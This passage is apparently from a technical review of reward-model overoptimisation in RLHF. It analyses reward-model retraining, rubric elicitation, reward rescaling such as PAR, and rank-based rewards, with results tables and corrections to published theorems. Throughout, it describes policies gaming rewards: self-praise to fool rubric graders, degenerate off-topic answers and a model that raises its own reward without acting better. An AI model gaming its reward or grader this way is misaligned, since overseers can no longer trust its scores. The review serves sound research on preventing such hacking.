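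Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but every set-up still showed some after the fourth. For most methods, gains diminished after three rounds, far short of what the formula predicts. However, the experiment doesn't test the formula directly, because some of the policies restarted each round and so did not accumulate distance.

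Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The length example suggests why. If the linear model were trained only on comparisons of answers around 300 words, it would learn that every extra 100 words lowers the reward by 2 points, which is as wrong for short answers as the first model was for long ones. A more flexible model trained on both sets of comparisons could learn that the best length lies in between.

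The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original supervised model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so a better reward model doesn't always undo what the policy learned from a worse one.

### Making old comparisons fit the new policy

New human labels are slow and costly, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. When they retrain the reward model, each pair of answers gets the weight

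$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts 100 times as much. With enough data, the weighted fit converges on the best reward model for the current policy.

Weighting the pairs increases variance, because a few pairs can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues discuss flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but brings back some bias. Weighting also can't make up for missing data. If no original answer came close to 300 words, the reward model can't learn from the weighted pairs that such answers are too long. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, Ackermann and colleagues report significantly better results than PPO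 with a frozen reward model, DPO and two related corrections.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, select comparisons instead of weighting them. Their "inverse alignment problem" is to find the best reward model for a fixed policy and a fixed set of comparisons. They pause PPO training, have the policy answer the dataset's prompts, and use an embedding model to measure how similar in style each answer is to the preferred and rejected ones. They then fine-tune the reward model on up to 2,000 of the closest comparisons and resume training.

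They tried four selection rules on GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter model, with about 75,000 HH-RLHF comparisons to choose from. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, judged which policy's answers were more helpful. The table gives the win rates against ordinary PPO after each of two rounds. The reward model for ordinary PPO was trained on either 2,000 random comparisons or all 75,000.

| Comparisons selected for similarity to | Against 2,000 random | Against all 75,000 |
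|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 54%, then 55% | 38%, then 41% |
| Either answer, half each | 50%, then 53% | 36%, then 55% |
| The rejected answer | 53%, then 57% | 37%, then 55% |
| The preferred answer | 56%, then 59% | 40%, then 41% |

Selected comparisons did somewhat better than the same number of random ones. Every version lost to the full dataset after the first round, but two beat it after the second. The version that did best against the random comparisons lost to the full dataset, so the results don't identify a best selection rule. Each figure is based on 1,000 judgements, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points either way, not including differences between training runs. The second-round policies had also received more PPO training, so their improvement isn't due to the retrained reward model alone. Krishna and Sahoo list the use of only two rounds, the small model and the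 lack of human judges as limitations.

### Adding criteria during training

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model grader checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. If the rubric is static, the policy can exploit whatever the rubric omits. In one known exploit, self-praise, the policy writes that its advice is highly relevant, and the grader scores the answer as if that were true.

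In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) extend the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini model looks for differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written list. The reward is still absolute because the grader scores each answer alone, and the comparisons are used only to find new criteria.

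They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on two chat benchmarks.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus comparisons with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

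The gain of up to 8.6 points on AlpacaEval falls to 3.5 or less after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 37.6% or 38.1%. Criteria from comparisons did better than criteria from single answers, but the single answers came from the initial policy, while the comparisons included answers from the current policy, where new exploits appear. The advantage may therefore come from seeing those newer answers rather than from comparing answers.

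Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the expected gradient is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding the right criteria therefore reduces a fixed error. The bound doesn't cover mistakes by the grader or unsuitable criteria from o3-mini, and neither model changes during training.

### Training the policy and the reward together

Some recent methods also train the reward model during the run. They differ most in how they stop the policy and the reward model from drifting off together.

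*Cooper* (2025) continues to train the reward model, using tasks with checkable answers. The reward model scores a group of responses for GRPO. A rule then picks out a correct response, another language model writes an incorrect version of it, and the reward model is trained on these pairs. The rule keeps the reward tied to correct answers, but it can't be used for open-ended requests.

*EvoLM* (2026), which has no such rule, trains one model to write rubrics and another, the policy, to answer questions, while a frozen judge applies the rubrics. The policy trains for a set number of steps with the rubric writer fixed, and the rubric writer then trains for the same number on preference pairs built from the policy's outputs. As the answers change, the rubric writer has to find new criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, but the judge's errors stay the same.

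*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also alternates between improving the policy with the current reward model and updating the reward model to tell the new policy's responses apart. It treats the ideal distribution of answers as unknown. The reward model learns from the policy's own updates, so if an update made the answers worse, the reward model could learn to favour the mistake.

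In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the policy and the reward model are the same model. An agent writes guidance for itself before each action, and a single GRPO objective trains both the guidance and the actions. The guidance also contributes to the reward, with a weight that follows a schedule over training. This schedule matters a good deal because a model that helps set its own reward can raise that reward without acting better.

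### Can a moving reward cause instability?

Updating the reward model can itself make training unstable. Retraining may change the prompt offsets or the overall score level, which differed between the two reward models that Dong and colleagues trained. If PPO switched to the new model without correcting for this, its value function would still predict the old level, and every answer would score much higher or lower than predicted until the value function adjusted. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the group mean.

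The direction of the reward can also swing back and forth. Suppose the linear reward model in the length example is trained only on the latest comparisons. When the policy's answers are around 300 words, the model rewards shorter ones. If the policy has shrunk its answers to 100 words by the next update, the new reward model rewards longer ones. Each reward model is accurate about its own training data, yet the policy never settles at 200 words. Updating more often makes the swings smaller, because the policy changes less between updates. Keeping some older comparisons in the training data, as *DeepSeekMath* does, also dampens the swings.

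Evidence on how often to update the reward is mostly indirect. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally retrain the reward model after every policy update, but that would take too many resources, so they retrain it after a fixed number of updates. Rezaei and colleagues can change the reward at every step because adding criteria requires no retraining. The formula from Gao and colleagues implies that more frequent updates help, with diminishing returns, since going from one reward model to two adds as much over a given distance as going from two to four. They expect the formula to fail when the distance between updates is very short.

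Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The distance $d$ therefore grew at a roughly constant rate, so the policy would move about the same distance between reward model updates if they were a fixed number of steps apart. A different learning rate or penalty would change that distance, so an interval that suits one run may be too long for another. Checking the reward model against a small set of fresh comparisons would show more directly when it needs retraining.

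## Can the scores be rescaled to make training stable?

Developers can rescale a reward model's scores by applying a formula to each score before the policy learns from it. Unlike retraining the reward model during a run, this takes no fresh labels and almost no computing time.

### Shifting, dividing and clipping

Centring subtracts a constant from every score, often a running mean of recent scores. The constant acts as a baseline shared by all prompts, which reduces noise but does not remove the offsets between prompts.

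Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation $s$ multiplies the reward's part of the gradient by $1/s$. The KL penalty keeps its size, so its weight relative to the reward increases as $s$ grows. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that $s$ kept rising during PPO training. The rewards shrank, the policy learned slowly, and training went better without the division.

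Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and every score below a floor with the floor. Any two responses above the ceiling then get the same score. (PPO's own clipping acts on probability ratios instead.) In the length example, the reward model gave answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9. With a ceiling of 5, the last three all get 5, and a KL penalty would favour the shortest of them, which is also the best. But that ceiling works only because the reward model starts to go wrong at that score. A ceiling of 4 would stop the policy at about 150 words, and a ceiling of 9 would let it reach 400.

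### Subtracting the starting model's scores

Shen and colleagues propose a separate shift for each prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised model answers every training prompt $k$ times and the reward model scores the answers. PPO then trains on the contrastive reward

$$r^{\text{RL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{base}}).$$

The subtraction removes the prompt offset, as GRPO's group mean does. GRPO needs several new responses to each prompt at every step, but these baselines only need to be computed once. Even one baseline answer removes most of a large offset.

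In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B on three datasets: HH-RLHF, a set of Reddit summaries, and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, and its choice counted if it was the same both times. Three people voted on the remaining pairs. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against ordinary PPO.

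| Dataset | GPT-4 with human votes | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 23.0 | 9.8 |
| Summaries | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| PKU safety | 6.1 | 7.1 |

Some of these numbers look unreliable. The 23.0 is based on the same wins, ties and losses that the paper reports for a different comparison, with DPO on summaries. Another table in the paper gives 18.5 for helpfulness. The percentages behind the 28.0 add up to 103. With about 100 prompts, margins like these have a sampling error of 13 to 18 points either way, so the safety result could easily be chance.

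Results on other measures are mixed. UltraRM, a public reward model, ranked the new method's answers above ordinary PPO's on 51.8% of the PKU prompts, while another, PairRM, ranked them higher on 76.3%. When Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, the new method scored 6.90 on a chat benchmark and PPO scored 6.88. Prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers succeeded 4.3% of the time with the new method and 11.6% with PPO.

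### Why would this baseline help?

The subtracted average depends only on the prompt, so it can't change which response is best, the expected gradient, or the best policy under a KL penalty. Even so, Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why their reward should handle errors better.

In the theorem's simplified setting, every score is 0 or 1 and there is one baseline response. Let $c_0$ be the chance that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, and $c_1$ the chance that it gives a good response a 0. Write $r$ for the score of the policy's response, $r^{\text{base}}$ for the baseline's score and $p$ for the share of the policy's responses that are good. Theorem 3.1 then states that

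$$\mathbb{E}[r - r^{\text{base}}] = (1 - c_0 - c_1)\,\Pr(r \ne r^{\text{base}})\,(2p - 1).$$

Shen and colleagues interpret the first factor as a penalty for uncertainty, since a prompt counts for less when the reward model often misjudges it. They argue that the second encourages answers that differ from the baseline and that the third gives difficult prompts less weight.

The formula fails at the start of training, when the policy and the starting model are the same and the average difference between their scores is zero. If 80% of their responses are good and the reward model makes no errors, the right-hand side is instead $1 \times 0.32 \times 0.6 \approx 0.19$. The proof assumes that the two scores are equally likely to match whether the policy's response is good or bad. With an accurate reward model, this is true only if the baseline scores 1 exactly half the time.

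A correct version is simpler. If the reward model has the same error rates for both responses, and a share $p_0$ of the starting model's responses are good, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r - r^{\text{base}}] = (1 - c_0 - c_1)(p - p_0).$$

The first factor is the same $J$ that shrinks the gradient when a checker's verdicts are flipped at random. It appears with or without a baseline, so contrastive rewards don't add a penalty for uncertainty.

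Any gain from a contrastive reward must come from how PPO handles a limited number of samples. The contrastive reward leaves PPO's value function much less of each prompt's offset to learn, and smaller offsets reduce the one-sided updates that clipping can cause.

The improvement could also come from another change. Once Shen and colleagues had stopped dividing by the standard deviation, they found that subtracting the baseline acted like a lower learning rate. To compensate, they multiplied the contrastive reward by

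$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the original scores}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive rewards}}.$$

The denominator is near zero early in training, so $\lambda$ can be very large. If the original scores average 3 and the contrastive rewards average 0.1, $\lambda$ is 30. Gaps between responses become 30 times as wide, which has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL penalty by 30. Taken literally, the formula also reverses every preference if the two averages have opposite signs. Shen and colleagues don't state whether ordinary PPO kept the division that slowed learning in their own runs.

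Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tested the subtraction without $\lambda$ in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on contrastive rewards and on a bounded version of them. The unbounded version did much worse.

### Turning a score into a probability of winning

The bounded version, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows from three principles. The reward should have an upper limit, because very high scores often accompany reward hacking and make the value function harder to train. It should rise quickly at first and then level off, so that the policy learns fast early on and later gains little from pushing scores higher. It should also depend on the score's margin over a reference response, because the raw level varies between prompts regardless of quality.

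PAR compares each response with $M$ responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the average probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one of the references. With one reference, the reward changes with the margin as follows.

| Margin over the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
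|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |

Under PAR, raising the margin from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 0.0024. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, training on the raw scores would multiply the odds of a response with a margin of 10, relative to one with a margin of 6, by $e^{40}$, while training with PAR would multiply them by about 1.02.

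The curve also changes how much the policy gains from improving on different prompts. Suppose one change to the policy raises the margin on an easy prompt from 6 to 10, and another raises it on a hard prompt from 0 to 2. The first change adds more to the raw score, but the second adds much more to the PAR reward. A policy that always achieves a margin of 2 also earns a higher average PAR reward than one that alternates between 10 and $-4$, although the alternating policy has the higher average raw score.

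Centring matters more with the logistic curve than with raw scores. When the reward is linear in the score, a prompt offset cancels in the exact gradient. The logistic curve's slope varies, so an offset changes the gap between two rewards. Applied directly to the scores of 5.1 and 4.9 from the earlier example, the curve leaves a gap of 0.001, while the other prompt's scores of $-2.9$ and $-3.1$ end up 0.009 apart. Subtracting reference scores of 5 and $-3$ first makes both gaps 0.05. In the experiments, centred versions of several S-shaped curves all achieved higher win rates than uncentred ones.

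### Does Preference as Reward prevent reward hacking?

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on prompts from UltraFeedback and used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, as the judge. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, where the starting model counts as 50%. The first two columns use the policy after one pass through the prompts. The last column uses each run's checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

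| Reward used for PPO | Final win rate | Final, adjusted for length | Best checkpoint, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.4% | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Scaled by running minimum and maximum | 70.9% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 53.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 75.4% | 70.8% | 69.4% |

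By the end of training, the policy trained on the raw score had become almost useless. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, one such policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". PAR beat the minimum-maximum method by 4.4 points, or 3.8 after adjusting for length. Both figures are slightly below the five points claimed in the paper's abstract.

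PAR's advantage disappears in the last column. Every method produced a good policy at some point during training, and the raw score's best checkpoint was about as good as PAR's. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. It mainly helps developers who have no outside measure of quality for deciding when to stop training.

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved with the policy's scores. Fu and colleagues set the ceiling one running standard deviation above the running mean, so if the mean climbs from 5 to 9 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling climbs from 6 to 10. In the same study, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced reward hacking.

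The minimum-maximum method worked far better than subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, although both are linear. This may be because the full range of scores is several times their standard deviation, so dividing by the range makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also increased the win rate of ordinary PPO, though PAR did better than that run at similar reward model scores.

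When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, PAR kept its high win rate, while the minimum-maximum method did not. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten. For Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, PAR's win rate stayed above 60% from 10,000 to 30,000 steps, but reward hacking appeared towards the end.

That late failure is understandable, because PAR never becomes completely flat. Across the methods that reshape the score, the reward model's predicted probability of winning matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, and then the actual win rate fell suddenly. PAR still rewards the policy for raising the predicted probability from 0.8 to 1. The reward for each extra point shrinks, but nothing makes the curve flatten where the reward model stops being reliable.

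The experiments support the general shape of the curve but don't single out the logistic function. Fu and colleagues tried steeper logistic curves, the hyperbolic tangent and a polynomial approximation, and all did similarly well when centred. A curve that started shallow and steepened gave lower win rates early in training and led to reward hacking.

Their theoretical argument for the logistic function fails. They claim that the logistic function minimises the variance of the policy gradient among increasing curves from 0 to 1 that equal one half at zero. The proof reduces this to minimising the average squared reward when margins are normally distributed around zero. But the flatter curve $\sigma(z/10)$ meets the same conditions and has a smaller average squared reward, because its values stay closer to one half.

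### A bounded reward in a normalised group

PAR protects the policy by making differences between high scores tiny, but GRPO can enlarge them again when it divides by the standard deviation. For a group of two responses with margins of 6 and 10, the PAR rewards differ by only 0.0024. GRPO still gives the responses advantages of $-1$ and $+1$, as it would for any two unequal scores.

Larger groups behave much the same way. When a margin $z$ is large, $1 - \sigma(z)$ is almost exactly $e^{-z}$, so raising every margin in the group by a constant $h$ multiplies every difference between rewards by about $e^{-h}$. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the change. The table shows the result for groups of four, with one reference response.

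| Margins | Range of PAR rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0.48 | −1.51, −0.23, 0.59, 1.15 |
| 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0.0024 | −1.63, 0.03, 0.65, 0.96 |
| 9, 10, 11, 13 | 0.00012 | −1.63, 0.03, 0.65, 0.95 |

The second group's rewards vary 20 times as much as the third's, yet both groups push the policy equally hard, so the updates don't shrink as PAR's reward levels off. The curve still affects the relative sizes of the updates within a group. Normalising the raw margins 6, 7, 8 and 10 would give the top response an advantage of 1.52. PAR lowers this to 0.96 and pushes the worst response down harder.

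The limit returns at very large margins because many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation. A constant of $10^{-6}$ starts to dominate at margins of roughly 14, well above the scores at which reward hacking began in the PPO runs.

This result is derived mathematically, and the GRPO experiments by Fu and colleagues don't settle whether it matters in practice. They trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with GRPO and confirmed that linear rescaling made no difference, as the algebra requires. PAR did slightly better than the raw score late in training. They report no reward hacking in any run and attribute this to GRPO's normalisation. But they did not measure how many rewards were close to 1, so the policy may never have reached the flat part of the curve, in which case the runs provide little evidence about what happens there.

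Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, provides more direct evidence that division can make a bound ineffective. Wang trained Qwen3 models to act in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Completing a task earned 10 points. The model also predicted what it would observe next, and a small bonus rewarded improvements in those predictions. The bonus could change an episode's total reward by at most 0.1.

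Despite that limit, the bonus came to dominate training. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was the same for all of them, so the only differences came from the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. The division then enlarged those differences. The models learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Shrinking the bonus to a third or a tenth didn't help, because the division cancelled the change. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to its level without the bonus.

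Wang concludes that the principle of a bounded reward fails under group normalisation at the level of individual steps. The experiment doesn't test PAR itself, because the bonus was a separate reward for predictions, but it shows the same cancellation causing a collapse.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so PAR's flat top keeps its effect. For the group with margins of 6, 7, 8 and 10, subtracting only the mean gives advantages no larger than about 0.0015 in size. REINFORCE++ divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, which would preserve the effect only while other prompts in the batch had more varied rewards. If nearly every prompt had reached the flat part, that standard deviation would shrink too, and large updates would return.

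### A wrong order stays wrong

Rescaling scores with an increasing function keeps responses to a prompt in the same order, so if the reward model scores a worse answer higher, that answer still scores higher after rescaling. In the length example, if the 100-word answer is the reference, the four answers have margins of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and PAR gives them rewards of 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. The 400-word answer still gets the highest reward, although it has the lowest true score.

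PAR weakens the incentive to make that mistake. Going from 200 to 400 words raises the reward by 0.12, compared with 4 points on the raw scale, so a modest KL penalty might stop the policy near the right length. But where it stops depends on the curve and the penalty, and neither reflects when people start to find answers too long. PAR also flattens the reward for real improvements. If an excellent answer deserves its margin of 10, PAR rewards it barely more than an answer with a margin of 6.

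Some training methods use only the order of the scores, so applying an increasing function to the scores has no effect on training. Best-of-n sampling and RAFT, for example, choose the same response before and after rescaling. Fu and colleagues make the same point about online DPO, in which the reward model labels the better of two newly generated responses and the policy learns from that label.

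## Are comparisons a steadier reward than scores?

RAFT and best-of-n sampling use a reward model's scores only to pick the best response. Several newer methods compute the training update itself from comparisons between responses. The argument for this is that a reward model trained on comparisons predicts which response is better more reliably than how much better it is. Some of these methods use the difference between two scores, while others use only the order. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 10, a method based on differences treats the best one as 7 points ahead of the next, while a method based on order makes the same update as it would for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

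The source of the comparison also matters. If a program compares scores that a reward model gave to each response separately, the comparison adds no information. A judge that reads two responses side by side may detect differences that separate scores miss, or it may make new mistakes. Some studies change both the form of the reward and the judge at the same time, so their headline results don't show which change helped.

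### Training on the gap between two scores

An early method based on differences is Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which Wu and colleagues proposed as a replacement for PPO. It comes from rewriting the policy gradient. For one prompt, the exact gradient of the expected score is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y).$$

Subtracting the expected score as a baseline leaves this gradient unchanged. Because the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y_2)$ sum to one, the result is a sum over pairs:

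$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1}\Big(r(y_1) - \sum_{y_2}\pi_\theta(y_2)\,r(y_2)\Big)\nabla\pi_\theta(y_1) = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y_1).$$

Swapping the labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ doesn't change the total, and averaging the two versions gives

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big].$$

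The policy samples two responses, and training raises the odds of the higher-scoring response relative to the other in proportion to the gap between their scores.

A prompt offset adds the same constant to both scores, so it cancels in every sample as well as in the average. The earlier prompt with scores of 5.1 and 4.9 now produces the same updates as the one with scores of −2.9 and −3.1. If the two-answer policy gives each answer half the time, a pair containing both answers moves $z$ by +0.1, and a pair containing the same answer twice doesn't move it. The average update is +0.05, which is the exact gradient, and no sample moves $z$ in the wrong direction.

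But the reward model still scores each response alone. In a group of more than two responses, averaging the differences between one response's score and each of the others gives that score minus the mean of the others, which is the advantage RLOO uses. Before clipping, P3O is the same as RLOO with two responses per prompt. It removes offsets exactly but keeps the scale of the scores, so an outlier of 1,000 still produces a gap of nearly 1,000.

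P3O takes several steps on each batch, as PPO does, and therefore needs clipping. One version clips each response's probability ratio separately. The other clips the two responses jointly, and stops pushing on either one's probability once the log-odds between them have moved by $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction. Unlike PPO's clipping, joint clipping can't stop the push on one response while leaving the opposite push on the other in place. Wu and colleagues found joint clipping more stable.

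They tested P3O on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH-RLHF, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, P3O reached a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the starting model's 69.3% of the time. These comparisons used each method's highest-reward checkpoint, and P3O's had moved further from the starting model than PPO's.

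On the summaries, online DPO needed a 25% higher KL divergence than P3O to reach the same reward. On HH-RLHF, online DPO's answers won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O's according to the reward model, but only 45.4% according to GPT-4. This gap suggests some reward hacking.

The results favour P3O over PPO, but P3O also dropped the value function, updated whole responses instead of tokens and clipped differently. Testing P3O against an ordinary policy gradient that subtracts the group mean would have shown whether working with pairs helps.

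### Keeping only the order

Methods based on order ignore the scale of the scores as well as the offset. Pref-GRPO, from Wang and colleagues, rewards each response with its win rate against the other $G-1$ responses in its group:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(y_i \succ y_j),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would normalise scores.

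Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), from Niu and colleagues, starts from a ranking. Its pure version gives the response with rank $k_i$, where 1 is the best, a reward of

$$\frac{k_{\max}-k_i}{k_{\max}-1},$$

which runs from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. A hybrid version, for tasks with checkable answers, adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness score.

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), from Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, sets the advantage directly from the rank:

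$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(k_i-1)}{G-1}.$$

The best response always gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, instead count how many responses in the group each one equals or beats:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}(r_i \ge r_j).$$

They subtract the group's mean from $B_i$ but don't divide by its standard deviation. The table compares the resulting advantages for the scores 1, 2, 3 and 10.

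| Method | Advantages, from the lowest score to the highest |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the scores | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| Pref-GRPO, or RLRR's pure ranks with GRPO's division | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| GOPO | −2.00, −0.67, 0.67, 2.00 |
| Group Preference Reward Shaping | −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 |

The last three rows differ only by a constant factor, so when the order comes from the same scores and there are no ties, these methods differ only in step size.

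Comparisons and scores differ again when responses tie. If a checker only passes or fails responses, and a share $q$ of the group passes, many responses tie. Group Preference Reward Shaping counts a tie as a win, which makes its advantages $q$ times those from subtracting the mean from rewards of 1 and 0. When one response in eight passes, its advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.11, so hard questions count for much less. Without the division by the standard deviation, counting ties as losses would instead make easy questions count for less, and counting them as half a win would scale the advantages equally on all questions.

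A judge that compares responses in pairs may also produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each response then wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the group produces no update.

### What ranks fix, and what they leave

Niu and colleagues argue that ranks make training stable because they limit the variance of the reward. Ranks that always lie between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, whereas a reward model's scores have no such limit. But GRPO's standard formula divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages have a variance of 1 whether they come from ranks or scores. The limit on the reward's variance therefore doesn't make the updates smaller.

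Ranks protect the other responses from an outlier. The advantages for scores of 1, 2 and 3 stay the same whether the top score is 4, 10 or 1,000. Ranks also limit the outlier's own advantage more tightly. In a group of 8, the largest possible advantage is 1.53 with normalised ranks and 2.65 with normalised scores. In a group of 64, the figures are 1.71 and 7.94.

Choi and colleagues claim that GOPO has a further benefit in large groups. They show that its gradient stays within a fixed limit, while their limit for GRPO grows slowly with the group size. But their GRPO limit is looser than necessary. They calculate that GRPO's squared advantages average exactly 1, so the average size of an advantage can't exceed 1 at any group size. Under their assumptions, GRPO's whole gradient therefore has a fixed limit too, although a single response can still have a large effect.

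Near ties remain a problem. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have the same ranks as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a trivial difference still produces a full-sized update. Group Preference Reward Shaping leaves out the division, but this doesn't solve the problem because untied ranks have the same spread for every prompt.

Wang and colleagues present win rates as a solution to the illusory advantage that near ties create. They consider the larger variance of win rates, which spread from 0 to 1 instead of clustering, one of the main strengths of their method, Pref-GRPO. But Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the larger spread.

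If eight images are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, their win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks the images consistently. Without division by the standard deviation, the random choices would produce advantages 58% as large as those from a consistent ranking. Dividing makes the advantages the same size, so random choices update the model as strongly as a consistent ranking does.

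Random verdicts do have one advantage over verdicts that are always the same for a given pair. They limit the effect of a small, consistent bias. Suppose a reward model scores dark images 0.01 points too high. Ranking by score would then put a dark image above an equally good bright one every time. A judge with the same bias that chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities would pick the dark image only 50.25% of the time. Over 1,000 such pairs, the dark images would win about 5 more comparisons than the bright ones, instead of winning all 1,000. The remaining verdicts would be noise that averages out over many groups.

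So any gain from comparisons has to come from limiting outliers, from a better or more varied judge, or from some other change in the training method.

### Does order help when the scores stay the same?

The cleanest test keeps the same reward model but uses only the order of its scores. Niu and colleagues did this with two public 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and URM. They used them to train an already fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B model, then tested it on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks in fields such as law, finance and literature. The benchmark's own open-source critic model graded the answers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with images, converting scores from the reward model UnifiedReward into win rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the images on UniGenBench by checking whether each contained what the prompt asked for.

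| Reward model and test | Before training | Trained on scores | Trained on their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, WritingBench | 70.90 | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, WritingBench | 70.90 | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| UnifiedReward, UniGenBench | 61.30 | 63.62 | 64.32 |
| UnifiedReward, GenEval | 62.92 | 67.28 | 68.13 |

Order did better in all four cases, by 0.70 to 1.59 points. These gains are small, and the papers give no margins of error. The two image rows come from the same training runs, so they aren't independent. Still, the direction is consistent, and limiting outliers is the most likely explanation because the reward model's order didn't change.

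Comparisons may reduce reward hacking more than the scores show. Wang and colleagues report that using win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. They conclude that the form of the reward causes a significant part of the instability, independently of faults in the reward model. Their evidence for the reduced drift is a set of example images, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

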